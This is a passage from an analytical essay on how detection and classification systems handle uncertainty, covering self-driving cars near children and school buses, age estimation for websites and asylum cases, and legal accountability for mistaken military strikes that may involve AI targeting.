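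The detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no mobility aid. This makes the low score for cane users less worrying, because a car that stops for any pedestrian would stop for both. The wrong label would still matter if the software used it to predict how fast someone will cross. The volunteers were graduate students imitating people who use mobility aids, so the test may not cover how such people actually move.

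All these tests used single camera images, whereas self-driving cars combine a stream of images with other sensors. A detector's mistakes in consecutive images are not independent, because a child half hidden behind a parked car may stay half hidden in all of them. If the mistakes were independent, a detector that misses 43.9 per cent of children in one image would miss a child in five consecutive images only 1.6 per cent of the time.

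The problem affects ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking as well as research software. AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that recent systems failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40 per cent of the time after dark. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) adds that high-visibility clothing could make detection less likely in some cases.

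### A child outside a school

Robotaxis have now driven far enough to have a record around children. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the child had left a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

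Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used its model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, a claim that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) also quotes. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it would be at 14 mph.

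This comparison starts from the moment the child appeared and takes the car's speed as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to determine whether the car exercised appropriate caution before the child appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around it.

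Driving slightly slower could have prevented the collision. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. The collision took place in a 25 mph zone, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The calculation is rough, because the child would also have been in a slightly different position. It still supports the regulator's question, because a car could react well to a child it had detected while driving too fast to avoid others it had not yet detected.

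KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so such collisions are rare. Investigators would need a count of equally minor collisions by human drivers on similar streets to say whether the cars are safer around children than people are.

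Near misses are even harder to judge. In August 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen on a crossing. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, reports that her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said the car would not have hit her.

### Stopping for a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began passing such buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its software was designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's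 lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

This was an error of inference, since the software had already responded to the bus and begun to yield. Waymo changed the software in all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped, and said no collisions had occurred.

The problem continued after the fix. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers broke the same rule.

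The car correctly stopped and requested human help when its system was uncertain. The human answer removed the uncertainty that should have kept it stopped. A safer design could require stronger evidence for driving on than for staying stopped, since an unnecessary wait behind a school bus is usually short. For instance, a second person could have to confirm any "No".

According to an email from NHTSA to Waymo, the Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school. Stopping at those times would have been a form of abstention, because the cars would have avoided a situation they handled badly. In one incident, a car stopped briefly but then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

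On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations over school buses since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires somebody to notice and report the violation.

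### Why a car can brake for the unknown

A self-driving car approaching a dark shape only needs to detect that something solid may be in its path, not whether it is a child, a cane user or a fallen branch. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can often detect this when the camera's classifier is uncertain. An attacker has to classify a person before using force, but a car can avoid hitting people by the same action, however it classifies them.

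The two errors also differ greatly in the harm they do. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, then under the threshold formula given earlier, the car should stop once the probability that a person is in its way passes about 0.1 per cent. A car can also respond in stages, slowing when something looks odd and braking hard only if the danger grows. In Tempe, slowing at the first unstable label would have delayed the car by a few seconds.

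Needless braking can injure passengers, cause a rear-end collision, or hold up an ambulance. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. If a fleet covering that distance braked hard for nothing once every 10,000 miles, and one in 100 of those stops caused a collision, there would be two extra collisions a week. Drivers of ordinary cars may also switch off a system that keeps braking for shadows.

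Regulators therefore have to limit both errors. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US federal rule, includes tests in which a car must not brake sharply as it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, but it was wrong to suppress braking in an emergency and rely on a single operator to intervene without an alert.

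A self-driving car that brakes for everything in its way can still fail to protect children near a school bus. The car must wait for a stopped bus even when the road beside it is empty, because a child might step out from behind the bus. It therefore has to interpret the bus's signals as well as detect obstacles.

### Guessing age from a face

A self-driving car can brake for everyone, but age checks have no equivalent. A website that blocked all its visitors would protect children but be useless to adults, so it has to tell the two groups apart.

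One method is facial age estimation, in which software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the age of a new face. In May 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six such programs, using about 11 million photographs from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police records. On visa photographs, the estimates were off by an average of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in NIST's 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for female faces. NIST has continued to test newer programs, which may be more accurate.

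An average error of three years is too large for a website that simply admits everyone whose estimated age is 18 or more. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve with NIST's average of 3.1 years and are equally likely in either direction. The results then depend on the estimated age at which the website admits people without further proof:

| Estimated age required | 17-year-olds admitted | 20-year-olds asked for proof | 30-year-olds asked for proof |
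|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 15% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 90% | 10% |

In this example, adding a safety margin above the legal age cuts the share of underage people the check misses from 40 to 2 per cent, but it makes nearly every 20-year-old prove their age. British shops use the same margin under a policy called Challenge 25, which asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The real figures vary with the software, the camera and the person's sex and background. A program that tends to overestimate teenagers' ages needs a wider margin.

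The margin is a form of abstention, because a person with an estimated age of 22 gets a second check instead of an immediate decision. A passport can then settle the matter in a minute, though no document can do this for the figure by the ditch. Some young adults have no passport or driving licence, however, so the second check can be unfair to them.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 without needing an image of the user's face. It uses signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how the person uses it over time.

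If the software predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI applies the same restrictions when it is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information. Adults placed under these restrictions can regain full access by verifying their age through an outside company with a selfie or an identity document.

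The default of giving users of uncertain age the same protection as children closely resembles the rule in Article 50(1). How strongly either rule protects people depends on how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

Behaviour is weak evidence of age, just as it is weak evidence of membership of an armed group. A nurse on night shifts and a teenager who cannot sleep may both be active at three in the morning, and a teacher may ask for help with the same homework as a pupil. The model may also become less accurate when habits change, such as during school holidays. Children who learn which signals the model uses can imitate adults, and they can experiment more freely than a fighter can because a failed attempt has no consequences for them.

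### Disputed ages in the British asylum system

Some young people who seek asylum in Britain have no document proving their age. If someone says he is a child, Home Office policy lets border officials treat him as an adult if two of them separately conclude that his appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest he is significantly over 18. Otherwise they must give him the benefit of the doubt and treat him as a child until social workers from a local council have assessed his age. The Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has a rule even closer to Article 50(1). If the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe that someone may be both a trafficking victim and under 18, but are not certain of the person's age, they must assume the person is a child until an assessment determines it.

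A rule that gives young people the benefit of the doubt does not protect a child whom an official confidently mistakes for an adult. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that supports refugees, collected figures from councils for the first half of 2023 on young people whom officials had sent to adult accommodation or detention. Among those whose age a council then decided, more than half were found to be children. The share among everyone officials classed as adults may be lower, because people who really are adults have less reason to ask a council to look again. But the officials in the confirmed cases had believed that the young people were clearly adults, so the rule did not help.

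In July 2025 the government announced that it would test facial age estimation for such cases and aimed to introduce it during 2026 if the results were good. Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, called it the most cost-effective option. It would be quicker than a council's assessment and, unlike dental X-rays, would not expose anyone to radiation.

The technology is poorly suited to the hardest cases. With the bell curve used above, more than a fifth of 17-year-olds would get an estimate of 20 or higher. Hunger, violence and months of travel may also make a face look older, and few visa photographs show people in that condition. To measure the error for this group, the Home Office would need photographs of asylum seekers whose ages it knew for certain, but in disputed cases nobody knows the person's age for certain.

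The software's age estimate would be safest as a check on officials who are about to treat a young person as an adult. A low estimate could send the case to social workers, while a high one would leave the existing safeguards in place. If officials instead used a high estimate to deny someone the benefit of the doubt, the software would increase the risk of treating a child as an adult, which the policy exists to prevent.

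### When protection has a price for the protected

All these systems have to decide what to do with a person they cannot classify, but the cost of mistaken protection falls on different people:

| Setting | Default in case of doubt | Who pays if the protection was a mistake | How the mistake can be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in war | Treat the person as a civilian | Those whom a spared fighter later attacks | Further observation |
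| Self-driving car | Slow down or stop | Passengers and other road users | The car drives on |
| Age check with a margin | Ask for proof | Young adults | An identity document |
| ChatGPT | Apply the restrictions for teenagers | The adult user | A selfie or an identity document |
| British asylum system | Treat the person as a child | Children who may have to live with an adult, and the council | An assessment by social workers, or a court |

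The main difference from the law of war is that being classed as a child can harm the person it is meant to protect. A fighter benefits if soldiers mistake him for a civilian, but an adult whom a website mistakes for a child loses access to something lawful, or has to give a stranger a photograph or passport to get it back. A correct classification can also do harm, for example if it stops a 16-year-old from finding frank information about sexual health.

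That is a reason for age checks to weigh the two errors more evenly than an attacker should, and to restrict only what is dangerous to children. But an appeal also reduces the harm of mistaken protection. If an adult can regain access in a minute without the website keeping a copy of their passport, the website can reasonably use a wide margin. The same margin does much more harm if the appeal takes weeks, or if the company keeps the document and later loses it in a data breach. A civilian killed in an attack cannot appeal, so the law of war has to protect civilians before the attacker decides.

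Appeals also give a biased picture of how well a system works. Adults complain when a website takes them for children, but few 15-year-olds complain when it takes them for adults. The reverse is true in the asylum system, where children placed among adults have a strong reason to object, but adults placed in children's services do not. If a website's operators judge its age check by complaints, they will hear mainly from adults it has turned away, and may relax the check without learning how many children it was already letting through.

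## Who is accountable for a wrong classification?

An adult whom a website mistakes for a child can appeal, but when an army kills someone by mistake, the family can only ask who is accountable. The answer depends on which of four separate questions they mean.

| Question | Who has to answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack break the law of war? | The state | Whether it struck protected people or objects, or the attackers neglected feasible precautions |
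| Did anyone commit a crime? | An individual | What that person did, and what they knew or intended |
| Who must investigate? | The state whose forces attacked | Whether there is a credible allegation of a serious violation |
| Who must compensate? | The state | Whether there was a breach, although states sometimes pay without admitting one |

Compensation, discipline and criminal liability for a mistaken strike can differ widely, even when no classifier is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the planners had confused it with a Yugoslav arms agency. They had reportedly relied on an outdated map, according to Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike. The United States paid 4.5 million dollars to the victims and 28 million for the building. The CIA, which had proposed the target, dismissed one officer and disciplined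 six others, but nobody stood trial. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor cleared the aircrew because others had given them the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

### Honest mistakes

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake changes the answer to the first question in the table. On the strict view, a school is a civilian object whatever the attacker believes, so a state that aims at one breaks the law, and the attacker's belief affects only blame. Just Security starts from this view but notes that the United States considers the obligation met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful.

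The wording of the Protocol favours the strict view, because it protects civilian objects and not just objects that look civilian. But the duty to verify covers only what is feasible, which implies that someone can comply fully with the law and still be wrong. Britain and several other states also declared, when they joined the Protocol, that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

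The dispute matters less than it seems to, because even the lenient view requires the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who relies on a score of 0.97 has a good argument that the mistake was reasonable if the army tested the software on similar people in similar conditions. An officer with the same score but no such testing has a poor argument.

Accountability is harder to assign when everyone involved has a reasonable excuse. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who reviews a target using an old record will not discover that the record is wrong. The commander relies on the lawyer, the lawyer on the analyst, and the analyst on the database. Each may have acted reasonably, but it is unreasonable for an army never to check its database. A state's responsibility is better judged by what its armed forces as a whole could feasibly have found out, because otherwise the state could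 avoid responsibility by dividing the work among enough people.

### What makes it a crime

Criminal law judges individuals. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for most war crimes, including "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, so even an unreasonable mistake can be a defence. For example, a careless officer who sincerely believes a farmer is a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian.

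The law does not treat every careless mistake as a war crime, which leaves many avoidable deaths unpunished. The argument for this limit is that a war crime is among the gravest charges in law, and soldiers often have to decide quickly on bad information. If every careless mistake were a war crime, the term would cover both a tired analyst's error and the shelling of a market to terrorise its customers.

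Some tribunals have set a lower bar. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that attacking civilians "wilfully" included doing so recklessly but not merely negligently. A reckless attacker realises that the target may well be civilian and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent one fails to realise it but should have. An officer who fields a classifier could fall into any of these categories, depending on what the officer knew:

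- If tests on local people found few errors and reviewers had time to check each target, a wrong strike is probably an honest and reasonable mistake.
- If orders required such tests and the officer neglected them, the officer was negligent at least.
- If a field trial found that one in five flagged people was a civilian, and the officer still ordered strikes on flags alone, a court could call that reckless.
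- If the officer knew that a particular person was a protected civilian and attacked anyway, the attack was intentional.

A known error rate also raises a question about intent. Suppose tests show that one in ten people on a target list is a civilian, and an officer orders attacks on 100 of them. The officer doesn't know which are civilians, but can expect to kill about ten. The Rome Statute counts a consequence as intended if a person knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a prosecutor could argue that ten civilian deaths meet that description.

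The defence would reply that the officer never aimed at anyone he believed to be a civilian, and that every general in a long war knows some attacks will be mistakes. This reply is good if the errors were hard to avoid, but much weaker if the officer knew a short check would find half of the ten errors and refused to allow time for it. An error rate alone probably can't make a mistake a crime, but it is strong evidence of what the officer knew.

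Command responsibility seems to avoid this difficulty, since it makes commanders answerable for the crimes of subordinates they failed to control. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. Just Security describes the test as knowledge, or conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute applies that wording to civilian superiors.

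The lower standard is of limited help because it applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and if the analysts and pilots made honest mistakes, they didn't either. A prosecutor would then have to charge the commander for his own decision to field or trust the software, which again requires proving intent or recklessness.

American military law also has a less serious offence, dereliction of duty, which can be negligent. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, but not that the accused meant to hit a civilian. If written orders require local tests before anyone uses a classifier, a prosecutor can cite them to prove the duty, but there may be no one to charge if no order assigns the testing to anyone.

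### The legal argument over Minab

All of these standards appear in the argument over the school in Minab, which American missiles hit after planners relied on an outdated record. Just Security's March analysis treats the outdated intelligence as a breach of the duty to verify, but argues that the facts then known would not support a war crime prosecution, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school, and even gross negligence falls short of the Rome Statute's standard. It describes Article 92 as the most realistic way to punish an individual.

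Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, also from March, takes a similar view of the breach but does not decide whether it was a war crime. Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, said the attack could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". But Human Rights Watch counts serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly, and it wanted investigators to find out what those responsible knew about the school.

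In September, the UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Kampmark (2026), in *School Deaths and Narco Killings*, quotes the mission's reasons: the United States had not updated its databases, senior officials had publicly scorned the law of war, and the government had given less priority to limiting harm to civilians. The mission concluded that the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

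The disagreement comes partly from the legal tests. The mission and Human Rights Watch accept recklessness, whereas Just Security applies the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge. Just Security also considers a different offence, intentional attacks on civilian objects, while the mission considers indiscriminate attack. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, although the ICRC treats it as one under customary law.

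The mission also had a lower standard of proof than a criminal court, needing only reasonable grounds rather than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The mission qualified its finding by saying that it had received neither American answers to its questions nor the full internal inquiry. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes this caveat. It accepts without doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict, but rejects the mission's reasoning about them. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, is more sympathetic but thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

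The choice of offence is one weak point. An indiscriminate attack usually means one not directed at a specific military objective. The mission found that this missile hit exactly the building its planners chose, which looks like the opposite. The label makes sense if planners who haven't found out whether a building is military have not really directed the attack at a military objective, but that comes close to treating every serious failure to verify as a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The institute thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that those responsible would struggle to deny accepting the risk.

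A more serious weakness is that the mission attributes a state of mind to a country. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 knew what the building was but did not order the attack, and those who prepared the target reportedly did not know. A court cannot convict a person by combining one employee's knowledge with another's act. Scornful remarks by senior officials are evidence of a general attitude but do not establish what anyone believed about this building.

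CNN's report that senior commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence matters more, because it concerns identifiable people who may have known of the risk. Just Security had argued in March that command responsibility was unlikely without evidence of a specific warning about the school. The weight of a general warning depends on its wording. Recklessness is a plausible charge if a commander read that a large share of the entries was wrong and then cancelled the checks, but not if the warning was a routine line at the foot of each record.

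The timing of the missiles could also affect who is accountable. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) reports the mission's finding that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and that the second killed many children who had moved to the upper floor. Just Security, which counted three impacts, asks whether anyone checked what the first had hit before the others arrived. If someone saw children and could still have stopped a missile, ignorance would no longer be a defence. If the missiles were already in flight on a fixed programme, the question is why nobody had planned a pause.

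The public evidence clearly shows a breach of the duty to verify, but it does not establish an individual war crime. Dereliction seems the most likely charge, but according to Just Security it applies only to uniformed personnel, so it might not cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who was responsible for keeping the record up to date. Lawfare adds that the inquiry should consider whether the cuts to civilian protection staff helped to cause the attack. That would extend the inquiry to the officials who made the cuts, but it would be very hard to prove that they intended, or consciously accepted, an attack on a school.

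Prosecution also requires a court that can and will hear the case. The International Criminal Court could try Americans over a strike in Iran only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States can veto a referral. That leaves the American authorities, who have a duty under customary law to investigate credible allegations against their own forces. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission asked for independent investigations and full compensation for the victims. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, cautions that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die. The warning is fair for the first days, when nobody outside the military knows what the planners saw, but it doesn't justify keeping a finished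 inquiry secret.

### A death in Iraq

In another case, the military could not say whether software had played any part. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said.

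The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother said a strike had hit a parked car a few metres from him. When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

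The two statements are compatible, but the family learns almost nothing from them. The absence of any indication of AI in the files is evidence that it wasn't used only if the files would otherwise have mentioned it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. If investigators never ask about software, their files won't mention it even if it chose the car.

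Al-Rawi could have been a bystander near a lawful target, in which case the software might have classified the car correctly. An inquiry would have to establish what the planners thought the car was, whether they were correct, and whether they had looked for people beside it. In January 2025, the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence that contained none of this information. The family says it received no payment from the US military.

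### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a deeper problem than missing files. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the behaviour of a machine that learns, because its makers and users cannot fully predict or control it. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that a programmer who warned the army about the software's limits has done nothing wrong, that the commander did not choose the victim, and that the machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, since a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death.

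One reply is that commanders already use weapons whose individual effects they can't predict. A gunner knows that some shells will land wide of the target but not which ones, and is still responsible for firing near a village. An officer who sets a threshold also accepts an error rate without knowing who will be harmed. If he chose 0.80 when 0.99 would have worked, he can be asked to justify the extra deaths. Sparrow anticipated this comparison and thought it would fail once a machine truly chose for itself. But the systems now in use compute scores from data that people collected and apply thresholds that people set, and those people can answer for their decisions.

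The reply holds only to the extent that someone knows the classifier's error rate. Shells scatter in much the same way from place to place, but a classifier can become less accurate without warning where people dress differently. Accountability then depends on who had the job of testing it there. If nobody did, whoever approved the system for use without assigning that job is responsible for the failure.

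Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would ensure that someone was accountable for each death, and a general whose career depended on the software might ask better questions before approving it. But a criminal court could not convict the general for an unforeseeable error merely because he had volunteered to take the blame, so the proposal suits dismissal and demotion much better than prison.

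With decision-support software there appears to be no gap in accountability, because a person approves every target, but that person may take all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst given 20 seconds for each name would fit this description. The operator in Tempe partly fit it, although she had also been looking at her phone. People should be held responsible according to how much control they had, so the officer who allowed only 20 seconds should bear more responsibility than the analyst who obeyed.

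In some cases, a protected person will still die even though everyone took reasonable care. Such cases also occur without learned perception. After the Kabul strike, which relied on human analysts, the Pentagon decided in December 2021 that nobody would be punished. Learned perception can make such outcomes more common by spreading one decision among data collectors, engineers, testers and users.

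### Paying without proving guilt

In a 2016 article, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations that nobody intended, so no one would be guilty of a war crime. She proposed making states liable to pay compensation for these "war torts", just as ordinary courts award damages for civil wrongs. In 2022 she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

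Existing law obliges a state to compensate for its breaches, whether or not any individual is guilty. But the state owes this compensation mainly to other states, and a family usually has no court in which to claim it. What victims receive therefore depends heavily on who represents them. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about 249,000 dollars each. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the United States paid families about 6,000 dollars for each death. It did not admit legal liability in either case.

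War torts would make such payments less arbitrary and remove the need to prove what went on inside a model or an officer's mind. An army that had to pay for every civilian it killed by mistake would also have a financial reason to find out how often its software was wrong. A rich state might pay and carry on as before, so compensation can't replace criminal law for deliberate and reckless attacks. A more practical obstacle is that states would have to agree to a tribunal that could order them to pay in the middle of a war, and few are likely to.

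Suppliers are even harder to hold liable, at least in American courts. Relatives of some passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law bars suits over the armed forces' wartime combat activities and the court extended that protection to the contractors. Outside combat, a supplier can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.

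A company that sells a classifier may not know where an army will use it, but it knows the training data, the test results and the default threshold. It should be liable if it conceals, for example, that the model fails on people who use crutches. Holding it liable for every wrong strike would be harder to defend, since the army chooses where to use the classifier, what threshold to set and how much time to allow for review. Contracts could impose some of this liability without new legislation, for instance by requiring the company to repay the army if the company withheld test results.

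### Naming someone in advance

Civilian law has begun to settle such questions before an accident happens. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "authorised self-driving entity" to be responsible for each model of car that the government authorises to drive itself. This entity will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must make sure the car keeps meeting the safety requirements. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If nobody on board is in charge of the car, a licensed operator has its own duties.

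The act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold or falsify important safety information. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent others, without assigning blame. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to work out whether a sensor, an update or a mislabelled training image caused the crash. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

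The European Union has approached the problem through the law on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

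That presumption would matter a great deal in a case like al-Rawi's, because the military now loses nothing by having "no way of knowing" whether software helped to choose a target. If a tribunal presumed that software had helped and had failed, unless the military produced the records, the military would soon start keeping them.

Neither law was designed for combat, and both depend on institutions that don't exist in war. A British regulator can withdraw a car's authorisation, while an army mostly regulates itself. But an army could name an officer for each targeting system to approve its threshold, where staff may use it and the tests it must pass. That officer would also need the power to switch the system off. Otherwise, blame for its errors would only shift to someone more senior who still had too little control over it.

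### What an inquiry would need

Naming a responsible officer achieves little if investigators cannot reconstruct what happened. For each recommendation that leads to an attack, they would need at least the following:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The inputs, with the source and date of each | Whether an image or database entry was out of date |
| The score, and what it was a score for | Whether 0.71 meant "rifle" or "fighter" |
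| The model version and its test results | Whether anyone had tested that version on similar people |
| The threshold, and who set it | Who accepted the expected rate of error |
| The reviewer, the time spent and the evidence opened | Whether the person checked the target or only approved it |
| Contrary evidence and warnings | Who knew of a reason for doubt, and when |

Evidence against a classification is the hardest to preserve, because a system can log only the information it receives. The 2019 note about the school was in a different tool, so even a complete log of the Maven Smart System would not have contained it. Investigators would have to search other databases and ask people what they had noticed. They would also need the recommendations that reviewers rejected, because they could not tell from the approved ones alone whether reviewers ever rejected any.

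Keeping the images and text behind each recommendation would take little storage. At ten megabytes each, 1,000 recommendations would take up ten gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, already attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed with the target file until the strike, the military could at least say whether AI had been used.

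Secrecy is a better reason to hesitate, because a log would show an enemy what the sensors can detect. Investigators with security clearance could read it without publishing it, as long as the command under investigation did not hold the only copy. Fogarty could correct the *Vincennes* crew's account in 1988 because the ship had kept such a record.
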